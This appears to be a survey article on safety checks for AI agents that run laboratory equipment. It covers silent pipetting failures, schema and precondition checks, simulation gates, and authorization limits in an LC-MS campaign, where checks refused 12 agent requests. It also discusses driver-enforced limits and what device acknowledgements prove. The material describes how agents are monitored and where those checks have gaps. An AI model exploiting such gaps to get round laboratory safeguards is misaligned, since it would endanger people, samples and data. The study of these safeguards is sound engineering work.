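# Safety of AI agents that run laboratory equipment: confirming, checking and undoing experimental steps

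## What does an automated experiment consist of, and where does it fail?

A self-driving laboratory is an automated laboratory in which software chooses the next experiment from the results of earlier ones. Most of its machines are also found in ordinary laboratories: liquid handlers (robots that pipette), arms that carry plates and vials, incubators, pumps, reactors and measuring instruments. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* (Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia, 2026) traces robot arms on the laboratory bench back to the 1980s and unattended drug-screening lines to the following decades. Agents are newer. An agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that chooses actions and issues them through software tools. In some laboratories an agent now plans the experiment, sends it to the machines and interprets the results, often overnight.

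Laboratory machines have changed less than experiment planning has. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia found that most laboratory robots still follow fixed scripts, with little perception and little ability to handle their own errors. The person who used to notice a crooked plate or an empty pipette tip is no longer there, and most laboratories have nothing that fully does that job.

### The running example

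Suppose a laboratory wants to know how strongly a compound blocks an enzyme. The agent orders an eight-step twofold serial dilution. The liquid handler's deck holds a plate, which is a plastic tray of small wells. The first well of a row contains 200 microlitres of the compound at 100 micromolar, and each of the next eight contains 100 microlitres of plain buffer. The handler moves 100 microlitres from the first well to the second and mixes, then moves 100 microlitres from the second to the third, and so on along the row. It discards 100 microlitres from the ninth well so that all nine end with the same volume. Each step halves the concentration, so after *k* steps it is 100/2^*k* micromolar, or about 0.39 micromolar in the last well. Each well after the first gets its compound from the well before it, so one bad transfer early in the row changes the concentrations in the wells that follow.

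A tenth well, with buffer alone, serves as a control. The handler adds the same small amount of enzyme and colour-forming reagent to every well, and an arm carries the plate to a reader, which measures how much light each well absorbs. Software fits an S-shaped dose-response curve to the readings. The midpoint of the curve is the concentration at which the compound has half its full effect. The agent uses that number to choose the next plate, which might test a narrower range of concentrations or a different compound.

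Pipetting and moving the plate to the plate reader are wet steps, which handle material, whether liquid, powder, cells or gas. Fitting the curve and choosing the next plate are dry steps, which happen entirely in software. Some laboratories, however, use "dry" for powder handling, and many call a rehearsal without reagents a dry run. *AutoLabs*, which describes agents that write robot instructions, includes such a rehearsal, in which the robot's arms do not move.

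### From agent to device and back

The agent controls the pipette indirectly, by sending a request such as "dilute row A twofold, eight steps" to the orchestrator. This software turns a plan into an ordered set of device commands and records where everything is. It looks up the plate's slot, reserves the tips and the reader, and issues the eight transfers in order. Each transfer passes through a driver, which translates a standard command into one that the particular device accepts.

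A readable request can look very different from the command an instrument receives. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. A request to turn a valve to position 5 becomes the characters G005, and a request to pump a given volume at a given rate becomes a string of raw bytes. Some centrifuges take a speed in revolutions per minute and others a force in multiples of gravity, and the conversion depends on the rotor. Shared standards such as SiLA 2 and OPC UA remove some of this translation work, but Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia note that many instruments still lack a mature description in such a standard.

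Evidence passes back through the same chain in reverse. The device returns an acknowledgement, a message that it has received, started or finished a command. The plate reader returns numbers, the orchestrator stores them, and the analysis software reduces them to a curve and a midpoint. *Closing the loop* (Spannenkrebs, Eiermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotic platform in Darmstadt that sent both instructions and results through a shared database. The platform searched for the best dose of inducer, the chemical that switches on protein production in engineered bacteria. An optimiser wrote the next pipetting volumes into the database, the vendor's control software fetched them and sent them to the machines through its own drivers, and an importer brought the plate reader's measurements back into the database.

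Detail is lost as information passes from the equipment up to the agent. ScatterLab, a system that makes gold nanoparticles and measures them in an X-ray beam, logs every action of its modules. Anker, Jensen and colleagues (2026) give a typical entry in *Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns*: "pump for 242.2 ms with a speed of 0.6 mL/s". The pump should have moved about 0.15 mL, but the entry could be the same if the line were full of air.

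*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the details of a measurement failure did not reach the agent. The agent directed RAISE, a platform that mixes liquids and photographs a droplet to find its contact angle, the angle at which the droplet's edge meets the surface. A backlight had shifted slightly, so the image software could no longer trace the droplet's outline. The agent received only a missing value, and the experimentalist traced the problem to the backlight.

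### Where failures arise

A fault can occur anywhere on this path. An announced failure produces an error message or a halt. A silent failure is a step that goes wrong while every device reports success.

| Where it arises | In the dilution example | Announced or silent |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent leaves out the mixing after each transfer | Silent, since every command is valid |
| Command | The request has a wrong volume or a wrong slot | Announced if the value is impossible, silent if it is merely wrong |
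| Communication | The connection drops in the middle of a transfer | Announced, but the state of the well is uncertain |
| Motion | The arm misses the plate or drops it | Often announced by a halt |
| Material | The tip draws in an air bubble | Silent unless the handler has suitable sensors |
| Measurement | The reader has drifted out of calibration | Usually silent |
| Analysis | The software matches readings to the wrong wells | Usually silent |

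Plan failures are common when language models write the plans. *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites work at an automated chemistry laboratory in which experts judged only 24.9% of 607 protocols executable. People also write faulty plans. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of eleven supposedly correct protocols from the tutorials and library of Opentrons, which makes low-cost liquid handlers, reused a pipette tip wrongly. Such a protocol can contaminate the wells and still run to the end without an error message.

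Yang and colleagues point out that when a connection is lost and a command times out, the controlling script may be unable to determine whether the command ran fully, partly or not at all. In the dilution, repeating the transfer might move twice the intended amount of liquid, and continuing to the next step might leave a well without any.

Whether a material failure goes undetected depends largely on the laboratory's equipment. The Opentrons OT-2, the model in Setty and colleagues' study, has no sensor for aspiration or liquid level, so its log does not record a missing tip or a short dispense. Hamilton and Tecan sell liquid handlers that monitor pressure during pipetting, in the $100,000 to $300,000 price range. *Construction of a Calibration Curve for Lycopene on a Liquid-Handling Platform* lists the liquid's viscosity and density among the influences on pipetting, along with humidity,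 temperature, air pressure, clogged heads and air bubbles.

Measurement failures can last for months. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an incubator whose sensor has drifted may keep reporting the set temperature while the chamber is at a different one. Analysis failures can persist after the experiment ends. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic materials, was first reported to have made 41 of 58 target compounds, a figure that Setty and colleagues still quote. The interpretation of the same samples later changed. According to *AI for Science in Space* (2026), the corrected publication gives 36 of 57 and revises some of the claims about which crystal phases the measurements had shown.

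A disappointing result may still be valid. *AI for Science in Space* distinguishes a negative result from an invalid measurement and from an operational fault such as a blocked line, and warns that blaming the hardware for every unwelcome result can suppress informative observations. For example, a flat dose-response curve could be caused by an inactive compound, a faulty plate reader, or a failure to transfer the compound out of its first well.

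*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) groups failures by what a remote operator would have to repair: a process that halts midway, a wrong set-up before the start, or a severe manipulation error such as a dropped vial. *LabRobFail* (2026) uses five categories (perception, grasping, motion, logic and safety) for more than 20,000 simulated robot operations. Both schemes suit a robot arm but have no obvious place for a bad calibration or a misread spectrum, so the table follows the path of the command and its evidence instead.

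The faults lead to injury, damaged equipment, lost samples and false data. Wu and colleagues name unintended robot motion, spills and damage to the laboratory among the consequences. Some hazards do not appear in a device's software. For example, a centrifuge that spins infectious material may need a sealed rotor, but Yang and colleagues note that typical programming interfaces carry no information about the seal.

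Protecting people and machines often means losing samples. When an error stopped the Darmstadt platform, the built-in safety features protected people and equipment, but the bacteria kept growing and the experiment often failed. Unlike the other losses, false data can arise without anything looking wrong at the bench. Transferring too little liquid into the second well does little harm until a person or an agent relies on the resulting curve.

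### What working platforms report

Misplaced labware (the plates, tubes, racks, vials and pipette tips that the machines handle) is a recurring problem in operating accounts. The laboratory-automation company Automata (2026) attributes roughly 80% of the errors associated with its robot arm to misplaced labware. The figure comes from the company's announcement of its own automatic recovery feature, and Automata doesn't give the number of errors or runs behind it. It covers only arm errors, so it doesn't show how often pipetting or measurement goes wrong.

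The problem dates back to at least 1990, when Castellani's *Comment* described a clinical-laboratory robot whose standard tips had the same part number as the tips supplied with it but thinner walls. They sat unevenly in the rack, and some rack positions failed so often that the laboratory could not use those positions. A person at a bench would hardly notice such variation, but Castellani called it "totally unacceptable when applied to a blind robot".

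Spannenkrebs and colleagues report that users consistently caused errors by putting labware in the wrong place or miscounting it during setup. The robot arm then reached into an empty slot, set a plate down on an occupied one, or gripped a whole stack instead of a single plate. Having a second person check the loading reduced the risk, and small lasers that pointed to the correct position greatly reduced misplacement. The system also stopped when discarded tips blocked the waste chute and then the arm, when equipment malfunctioned, and when plates fell for no apparent reason. The team installed cameras because it could not otherwise reconstruct what had happened, and it recommends an email or text alert once the control software has been unresponsive for more than ten minutes.

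All of those failures stopped the run or could have done so, but one other fault did not. When the robot pipetted inducer, its tips went too deep into the stock solution, droplets clung to the outside, and the wells received the wrong amount. This was the only fault on the list that no device reported. Control samples exposed it, and the team traced it with fluorescein, an easily measured fluorescent dye. It was probably also the most damaging fault, because the experiment's whole purpose was to find the best amount of inducer.

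ScatterLab's operating record covers four days at the MAX IV synchrotron in Sweden, where five experimentalists watched the system through live plots and camera feeds. Pumps sometimes failed to respond because of errors in the command queue or brief WiFi dropouts. Some measurements began with bubbles in the capillary or a sample misaligned with the beam. Most errors paused the system, and an operator restarted it from the last successful step. When a fault spoiled a measurement, marking the run as "failed" within a ten-second window kept the bad value from reaching the optimiser.

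Slower faults were harder to isolate in this way. The mixing module failed after experiment 26 of 56, and the optimiser learned from runs before and after the failure. Deposits also gradually built up on the glass cell through which lamps lit the reaction. Anker and colleagues concede that such setbacks may have made the experimental conditions drift.

Unlike Automata, the review *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) attributes the most frequent failures to violated constraints and poor models of what is feasible, as when software proposes a mixture that separates or clogs the dispenser. Both could be right, since the review covers an optimiser's choices while Automata covers the movements of an arm. Neither source gives the counts needed to tell which problem is larger.

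Studies of a few machines report both how many attempts failed and how many were made. *RoboDiff* describes a robot that loads frozen protein crystals into an X-ray beam at the European Synchrotron. *A soft cable loop based gripper for robotic automation of chemistry* reports an endurance test of about four and a half hours, in which each vial move took about eight seconds. Möller and colleagues list the invalid runs from RAISE and from RoboChem-Flex, a platform that runs reactions in flowing liquid.

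| Machine | What counts as a failure | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboDiff*, all of 2015 | Sample lost or not mountable | 272 of 9,872 | 2.7% |
| *RoboDiff*, last mounts of 2015 | Same, with detailed logs | 125 of 3,440 | 3.6% |
| Cable gripper | Failed vial move, always at the grasp | About 16 of 2,000 (estimated from the timings) | 0.8% |
| RAISE | No valid measurement | 3 of 27 | 11% |
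| RoboChem-Flex | Failed chemical analysis | 3 of 26 | 12% |

These shares can't be used to rank the machines, because the RoboDiff robot does one job thousands of times, while the two platforms at the bottom ran such short campaigns that a single fault changes the percentage considerably. The failures also differ in severity. Of the 125 logged RoboDiff errors, 63 lost the sample. In the other 62, the robot returned the sample to cold storage, often fit for another attempt. One of the three RAISE failures was a plan failure, in which the mixture required more ethanol than the available stock solutions allowed. All the counts include only detected failures.

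The same limit affects proposals for standard reporting. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) suggests that laboratories publish how long they run, and how many commands they complete, without human help. Its best results were 8 hours 12 minutes and 387 commands. But the control system marks a command complete based on the instrument's own report of success, so a silent failure could be counted as a success.

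Small failure rates add up over a long procedure. If each operation succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* operations all succeed with probability *p*^*n*. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 99% success per operation means that about 82% of 20-operation workflows finish without a failure. The dilution's eight transfers take 32 operations, counting four for each transfer (take a tip, draw, dispense and mix, drop the tip). About 72% of rows would come out right at 99% success per operation, and about 97% at 99.9%. These figures are a rough guide at best, because real faults are seldom independent. For example, one badly seated tip rack can spoil a whole row.

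Few laboratories publish the data needed for a better estimate. *LabRobFail* cites the scarcity of large-scale failure data as a reason for using simulation, and even the detailed accounts from Darmstadt and ScatterLab describe faults without giving a rate. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that reporting only unattended operating time can conceal the human labour behind a result. Canty, Bennett and colleagues observe in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that claims of operation without human intervention often leave out restocking and maintenance. For instance, the A-Lab's 353 experiments in 17 days still depended on people to clean, refill and deal with hardware faults.

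## What can be checked before a device moves?

The orchestrator is about to send the liquid handler the command for the first transfer of the dilution, which is to draw 100 microlitres from well A1, dispense it into A2 and mix. A mistake takes only a few seconds to fix at this point, but it may ruin the plate if it isn't caught until tomorrow. Software can run five checks on the command, though some errors pass all of them. It can check the command's form (a schema check), the recorded state of the deck (preconditions), the order of the steps, the outcome in a simulation, and whether anyone has authorized the action.

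### Fields, units and ranges

A schema check compares the command with a template. The command must name a source well, a destination well, a tip and a volume. The volume must be a number with a unit and lie within the pipette's range. If the agent omits the destination, asks for minus 100 microlitres or writes millilitres instead of microlitres, the check rejects the command. A request for 10 microlitres instead of 100 still passes if the pipette can handle both volumes, leaving A2 at about 9 micromolar instead of 50.

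*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory control system that checks that every command's name exists, that all the required inputs are there, and that their types and values are allowed. Engineers write and review a driver for each instrument, and the agent can call only the driver's public commands. It can't access vendor functions, connection details or unsafe internal operations. An agent may help improve a driver between runs, but it can't rewrite one during an experiment, and a new version becomes available only after review, validation and a restart.

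Restricting an agent to a reviewed driver rules out a class of errors. In the battery laboratory described earlier, an agent that composed the valve's command codes itself could send the valve any code. With a reviewed driver, it can only choose a valve position, though it can still choose the wrong one.

Many wrong values enter when a result passes from a dry step to a wet step. Suppose the agent's analysis calls for a starting concentration of 100 micromolar, but the orchestrator's field is in micrograms per millilitre. For a compound with a molecular weight of 400, 100 micrograms per millilitre is 250 micromolar. Every well in the row is then 2.5 times too concentrated, and the midpoint of the fitted curve comes out 2.5 times too low. A range check would miss the error because 100 is acceptable in either unit. The schema has to require a unit with the number, and the software has to convert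 the value to the field's unit.

Well maps cause similar trouble. A 96-well plate has eight lettered rows and twelve numbered columns. Well number 2 is A2 if the software counts along the rows, and B1 if it counts down the columns. Both wells exist, so both commands are valid. If the liquid handler and the analysis software count differently, the readings end up attached to the wrong concentrations.

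### The recorded state of the deck

Preconditions depend on what has already happened. The transfer needs at least 100 microlitres in A1, room for another 100 in A2, a clean tip on the pipette and no lid on the plate. To check these, the orchestrator needs a record of the deck that is updated with every step.

VERID, a system from Google, keeps such a record in a digital twin, a software model of the laboratory that stays linked to the real equipment. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) explains that the twin holds the position, shape and status of everything on the deck, including the volume and height of liquid in each well. An agent can check which troughs still hold enough reagent before it writes a command. The system also uses the record to reject attempts to draw from an empty well or pipette into a plate with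 its lid on.

Older tools also track volumes and tips, but often only in memory while one script runs. If the script crashes halfway through the dilution and a person starts a new script, the new record may show A1 as full again. To prevent this, VERID keeps its record across scripts and faults.

Even a lasting record can be wrong, because people and machines can enter incorrect values. If someone filled the buffer wells with 80 microlitres and entered 100, the transfer into A2 would meet every precondition but dilute the compound 1.8-fold instead of twofold.

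### Rules from three months of commands

Other conditions concern order, such as mixing a well before drawing from it or opening a door before an arm reaches through it. Somebody has to write these rules down, and it is hard to think of them all. In *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues started instead from three months of command traces from the Hein Lab, a robotic chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia.

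The team inferred rules from the command sequences. Some should hold in any automated laboratory, such as requiring a device's door to be open before an arm enters. Others seemed specific to the Hein Lab, such as adding solids to a container before liquids. The team then consulted the lab's researchers, who stressed collisions and the hotplate's temperature limit, and searched the experiment scripts for checks that programmers had already written. When an inferred rule conflicted with the researchers' safety criteria, the team used the researchers' criteria. The final set had eleven general rules and four specific to the Hein Lab.

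Mining can't show whether a rule is necessary or just reflects habit. Adding the solid before the liquid makes sense in a laboratory that measures solubility, but an agent that tries new procedures might have a good reason to reverse the order, and the rule would stop it. This is one reason to keep local rules separate from general ones, as RABIT does.

RABIT turns each rule into a condition on the state of the devices. For example, an arm may enter a device only if the device's door is open, and it may pick up an object only if its gripper is empty. A tracing program intercepts each command from the experiment script and passes it to RABIT before it runs. If a condition fails, RABIT halts the experiment and alerts the user. For arm movements, it can also test the whole path in a simulator. If the checks pass, RABIT predicts the state that should follow, lets the command run, reads the devices'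 actual state and halts if the two differ. The checks add about 0.03 seconds, or about two seconds with the simulator, mostly because of its graphical interface.

Wattoo and colleagues first broke every rule on purpose, in the simulator and on a test bench with inexpensive robot arms and cardboard models of the equipment. RABIT detected every violation. They then asked a collaborator to act as a naive programmer and put bugs into the scripts by deleting commands, reordering them or changing coordinates. RABIT caught 8 of the 16 bugs. After the team modified it, RABIT caught 12, and the simulator caught one more.

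The two higher scores probably overstate how well the tool works, because they come from the same 16 bugs that prompted the changes. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating the detection rate as the likelihood of catching unsafe behaviour in practice. However, RABIT raised no false alarms, and the version that caught 12 of the 16 bugs caught all six that could have broken expensive equipment. It caught only one of the three that would just have wasted material.

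The bugs that RABIT missed at first had physical causes. The two arms on the test bench came from different makers and shared no coordinate system, and converting between their coordinates gave an average error of 3 centimetres. RABIT therefore couldn't predict when the arms would collide, so the team let only one arm move at a time or put a software wall between them. Another arm was holding a vial, which made it longer than RABIT's model of it, and the vial hit the platform. One arm received coordinates it couldn't reach and skipped the move without an error message. It would then have gone straight to the next position along an untested path.

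One error still went undetected. When the collaborator deleted the command to pick up a vial, the experiment continued without the vial because the gripper had no sensor to show whether it held anything.

Setting up RABIT introduced new errors. A Hein Lab researcher took about three hours to describe the laboratory's devices in configuration files, and the team spent about four more hours debugging the entries. In one location, the researcher had typed a minus sign instead of a plus. Wattoo and colleagues suggest that a more precise schema for the configuration files could have caught this mistake.

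### When a language model writes the protocol

RABIT's bugs came from a person editing scripts. Once language models began to write whole protocols, researchers needed a way to reject faulty ones automatically. *Large language models for chemistry robotics* (Yoshikawa, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method. A language model translated plain-English instructions into XDL, a chemical programming language in which every action has a fixed name and a fixed set of properties. A rule-based verifier then checked the protocol for unknown actions, missing properties, and undeclared vessels or reagents.

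If the verifier found errors, it returned the faulty protocol to the model with a list of them, and the model tried again. The loop ended when a version passed or the attempts ran out. If a version passed, a separate planner turned it into robot arm movements.

The loop works because a specific error message gives the model something to correct. But the message only covers errors in the language, so a plan that passes can still have the wrong chemistry. If a heating step lacks a duration, the model can get the plan through the verifier by making one up. The dilution plan that omits the mixing would also pass.

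Later systems check more than the syntax of generated procedures. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin as an example of checking procedures against the constraints of the task, the field or the hardware. It also cites Strickland and colleagues, who separate the conversation in which an agent plans from the authorized execution of the plan. Delley and colleagues object that existing frameworks either assume each compiled operation will work ideally or lose their record of the laboratory when a script ends. They use the term "syntax-to-safety gap" for the difference between a command that the software accepts and one that the laboratory can safely carry out. They argue that inspecting code alone cannot close this gap, because whether a command is safe depends on conditions such as the current height of the liquid in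 a well.

### A rehearsal in software

VERID requires every block of commands to be simulated before it reaches the machines. The controller copies the current state of the digital twin and runs the commands on the copy, tracking volumes, tips, deck geometry and elapsed time, and fast-forwarding through incubations. For the dilution, this would show that the handler will run out of tips at the sixth transfer, even though each command passes when tested alone against the starting state.

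In one of the VERID trials, an agent had to bring four dye stocks to target concentrations in long troughs. It tried to lower all eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because eight tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long. Within the same turn, the agent changed its plan to mix with seven tips and take samples with four at a time. Without the simulation, the original move could have caused a collision.

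The same agent avoided an overflow by reasoning about volumes. Each trough could hold 15.7 millilitres and had to end up with 12. A trough already holding 12 millilitres could be diluted at most about 1.3-fold before overflowing, and the uncertainty in the stock concentrations was larger than that. So the agent planned to measure first, remove some liquid and then dilute.

How much a simulation catches depends on what its builders put into it. The RABIT team started with the robot maker's simulator, which didn't model the surrounding equipment, so an arm could pass through a hotplate on screen. The team added each device as a box, but its test user pointed out that a centrifuge is closer to a hemisphere and that the laboratory's thermoshaker has a bump on top. The simulator can miss collisions where a box is too small and block safe movements where it is too large. VERID's simulator does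 careful bookkeeping but doesn't calculate how liquids flow, so a bubble, a sticky sample or a half-blocked tip has no effect in the simulation.

### Permission, and the Toronto campaign

A command can be well formed, feasible and in the right order, and still be unwanted. For example, an agent might decide to repeat a dilution with the last of a scarce compound. An authorization check prevents this by confirming that a person has allowed the agent to take that action at that time. It doesn't catch a mistake that the person has approved, such as a plate with the wrong compound in well A1.

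The simplest check is to ask the user before each action that changes something. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes an agent for the laboratory software EOS with more than 40 tools. Those that only read information run automatically, and those that change something need the user's explicit approval. This works while someone is at the screen, but if a step needs approval overnight, the plate would wait until someone returns in the morning.

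Liu and colleagues at the University of Toronto instead had a researcher approve a set of limits once, then let the agent work within them. The agent, based on Claude Opus 5, controlled the order of injections into an LC-MS, an instrument that separates a mixture by liquid chromatography and identifies its components by mass spectrometry. People had prepared the samples by hand. Of the 28 wells used, 24 tested six oxidant systems at four loadings each for turning p-toluidine into an azo dye, and four were controls.

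The agent drafted the limits, which covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted wells. The researcher approved them and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. After that, every request went through a series of checks, and the agent had no other route to the instrument. Software around the agent compared the request with the limits and checked the state of the emergency stop. A second service confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to the right project. A third, on the instrument's computer, confirmed that the method was on an approved list, the instrument was free and its queue had room.

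During the campaign the agent made 465 tool calls in its main workspace, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Check | Requests stopped | Where it ran | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's permission switched off | 1 | Agent software | An injection before the researcher had allowed any |
| Campaign already exists | 2 | Agent software | A second set of limits for the same experiment |
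| Identical call repeated | 3 | Agent software | A runaway loop of submissions |
| Well already in the queue | 3 | Agent software | Two injections charged for one well |
| Instrument claimed by another session | 2 | Instrument computer | Competing submissions |
| Queue full | 1 | Instrument computer | More than 20 runs waiting |

Each refusal came with an explanation, and the agent adjusted. For example, when its permission to act was off, it posted the request in the project's shared workspace for the researcher to review.

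The 12 refusals were about 2.6% of the 465 calls, but that share doesn't measure risk, because the calls include harmless ones such as loading files and finding peaks. The refused requests were mostly duplicates and scheduling clashes. The agent never tried to use an unapproved method or exceed the injection limit, so the campaign didn't test those two checks. All 12 refusals came within the first 52 minutes. The longest period without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

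Two wells, B2 and C4, yielded no usable data. Every well should have contained a fixed amount of acetanilide, an internal standard that makes the samples comparable. The acetanilide peak was missing from both, so the agent flagged them as possible failed sample transfers. Organic chemists confirmed the agent's failure assignments. The agent also marked a third well, F2, as a poor draw. The checks had correctly passed these injections because the wells were registered, permitted and due for an approved method, but no check covered the wells' contents.

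The agent had already repeated B2 without success when the researcher asked for both failed wells, B2 and C4, to be run again at the end. The instrument's computer rejected the new B2 run because someone was operating the instrument directly from the vendor's software, and the log contains no further injection of C4. By then, the team had exported the record of the other twelve wells.

The campaign also showed that a limit the checks relied on could be changed without going through the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went directly into the campaign record. The researcher wanted the change, and the campaign used only 20 injections. Still, such a system needs a proper way to amend limits as much as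 it needs the checks, because people will change their minds during a run.

Nobody tried the emergency stop or the ordinary stop button during the campaign. By design, the emergency stop blocks new submissions and keeps the agent from starting again until a person releases it, but an injection already under way continues. Liu and colleagues also point out that their checks control which actions reach the instrument but don't assess whether a proposed experiment is chemically hazardous. That was tolerable here because people had already made the samples, but it would be a serious gap if the agent could order new reactions.

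The campaign went well scientifically. The agent ranked potassium permanganate far ahead of the other oxidants, and an independent analysis of the same measurements gave the same result. Liu and colleagues then replayed the saved data to see how the agent would choose wells under tighter limits. It typically reached the best well at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. In the one replay that allowed all 28 injections, it worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best well only at the 21st. A limit meant to contain an agent can therefore also change how it searches, although a single run is weak evidence for this.

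### Limits in the driver: the Model Hardware Standard

The Toronto checks were built around one instrument. The Model Hardware Standard (MHS), by contrast, is a common driver format meant for any device with a programmable interface. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened a research preview of MHS in August 2026. The standard grew out of a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus in the United States. An MHS driver offers simple "read" and "write" commands, for example to get or set a temperature, and lists the device on the network in a standard form so that agents can find it.

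The driver can also store facts that the device's code may not contain, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users write these facts as tags in ordinary language, or let an agent interview them and fill in the tags. The driver then generates a reference file for the agent from these tags, listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

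Checks against declared limits can fail if those limits are missing or wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a common driver "cannot infer accurate limits", guarantee complete tags or give a model an understanding of fluid dynamics. In the centrifuge example from the previous section, if nobody records that a sample needs a sealed rotor, the driver has no limit to enforce, and the agent gets a reference file that looks complete. The paper recommends including more information in such drivers, including units, calibration data, the age and uncertainty of sensor values, and which commands are safe to repeat. It also recommends an emergency stop that works independently of the model.

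The most direct test of these protections so far is a Carnegie Mellon University pilot. Anthropic's announcement includes only one sentence about it, on speed. The details here are second-hand, from *Model Hardware Standard*, an article in which the technology company noze summarises the accounts of several MHS partners.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers ran dose-response experiments by serial dilution, much like the running example. An agent coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and several cameras across three computers. The arm was controlled through job files in a folder, the liquid handler through a Windows scripting interface, and the plate reader only through an on-screen interface meant for a person with a mouse. Writing the drivers and coordination software took about eight hours, while a vendor usually needs several weeks. Experiments then ran about three times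 faster than before.

To test the safeguards, the researchers induced six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

These are sensible faults to test. A rotated plate is particularly hard to detect because A1 and H12 change places while every command stays valid, and checking the recorded state would not reveal the rotation. Detecting it requires observing the deck, presumably with the cameras in this case, so the pilot's checks are stronger than a comparison with stored data.

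Still, six successes prove little, because a system that missed one fault in ten at random would have about a 53% chance of blocking all six. A system that blocked only 61% of faults would do so about one time in twenty. The researchers also chose the six faults rather than sampling them at random, and a camera or a status query could reveal all of them before the run starts. They did not include a half-filled well, a loose tip or a mislabelled compound. As noze also notes, Anthropic had not published the specification by the end of August 2026, so outsiders could not examine how the driver enforces its limits.

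The pilot also produced a plan failure that none of the safeguards was set up to stop. The first plate started at 200 micrograms per millilitre, the readings saturated, and the curve fitted poorly, with an R² (the share of the variation that the curve explains) below 0.9. The agent discarded the plate, ran a fresh one starting at 100 micrograms per millilitre and accepted the result without human help. That was a reasonable repair, but a good fit doesn't show that the pipetting was accurate. If every transfer in the row carries over the same wrong proportion, the points still fall on a smooth S-shaped curve, but its slope and midpoint are wrong.

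### Valid commands, wrong liquids

Delley and colleagues ran into this kind of error when they asked an agent to make an 11-step twofold dilution of four dyes. The agent's commands were valid and passed VERID's simulation gate, but they used the default pipetting height, at the very bottom of the well, with five rounds of mixing in place.

The plate reader showed that each step had diluted the red, green and yellow dyes only about 1.4- to 1.5-fold, and the blue dye 1.6- to 1.8-fold. The dense dye had settled at the bottom, where the tips drew up liquid, so each transfer moved about 70% of it instead of half. Some tips were also pressed flat against the floor of the well, which partly blocked their openings. With the tips 1.5 millimetres higher and the mixing spread over the depth of the liquid, the average dilution factors rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

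In the running example, eight 1.45-fold dilutions would leave the last well at about 5 micromolar, some thirteen times the intended 0.39. A laboratory can add a rule about tip height to its checks only after it learns of this problem, and the next liquid may behave differently.

A wrong record is harder to guard against in advance, because the later checks rely on it. When the liquid handler reports that the first transfer is complete, the orchestrator subtracts 100 microlitres from A1 and adds them to A2 in its record. If the tip drew only air, the record now shows 200 microlitres of diluted compound in A2, but the well actually holds 100 microlitres of buffer. The next command asks for 100 microlitres from A2. It passes the schema check, the volume is sufficient, the order is right, the simulation runs without errors and the researcher has approved the plate. The handler then empties A2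 and carries plain buffer along the rest of the row.

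## What does a device's "done" message prove?

In that example, the liquid handler's "done" message was accurate. The handler had lowered the tip into A1, raised the plunger, moved to A2 and pushed the plunger down. It had no sensor to detect what was in the tip.

### Five meanings of an acknowledgement

An acknowledgement of a dispense command can mean that the device has received the command, accepted it, started dispensing, finished moving its motors, or delivered the right amount of liquid to the well. Each of these can be true while the next is false. A busy device can receive a command and reject it, an accepted command can wait in a queue, and a device can start dispensing and then jam.

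The plunger can also complete its stroke without delivering the right amount. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* notes that air-displacement pipettes, which move liquid with a cushion of air, don't accurately transfer liquids with viscosities above 100 centipoise, roughly 100 times that of water. A handler with such a pipette could draw too little of a syrupy sample and still report success.

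Most acknowledgements confirm at best that the device has finished moving, because the device detects this from its own motors and timers. Many confirm much less. Electropedia's *COMMAND ACKNOWLEDGED* (2022), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines the term as confirmation that the object has accepted the command. Even "done" can arrive before the work is finished. PSI's *Commands* (2017), a draft instrument protocol from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, specifies that devices return "done" in about the time a message takes to travel. After a command to heat a sample, "done" arrives while the sample is still cold, and the controlling software has to monitor a separate status value to determine whether the heating worked.

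Yang and colleagues describe the same distinction in instruments that use SCPI, a common command language for test equipment. Some commands return immediately, and many of these instruments have an "operation complete" query that waits until earlier commands have finished. If a programmer forgets the query, the orchestrator might send the arm to collect a plate that another machine is still using.

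### SiLA 2: commands a client can follow

The shared standard SiLA 2 gives each device a machine-readable list of its commands. It separates unobservable commands, which take very little time, from observable commands, which may take long enough to need progress reports. The *SiLA 2 Add-on* manual from CETONI, a syringe pump maker, gives dispensing as an example of an observable command.

For an observable command, the device first confirms that it has accepted the request and returns an identifier for that execution. The orchestrator can then subscribe to updates on the command's state, progress and estimated time remaining. The possible states are waiting, running, finished successfully and finished with an error. When the command finishes, the orchestrator requests the result.

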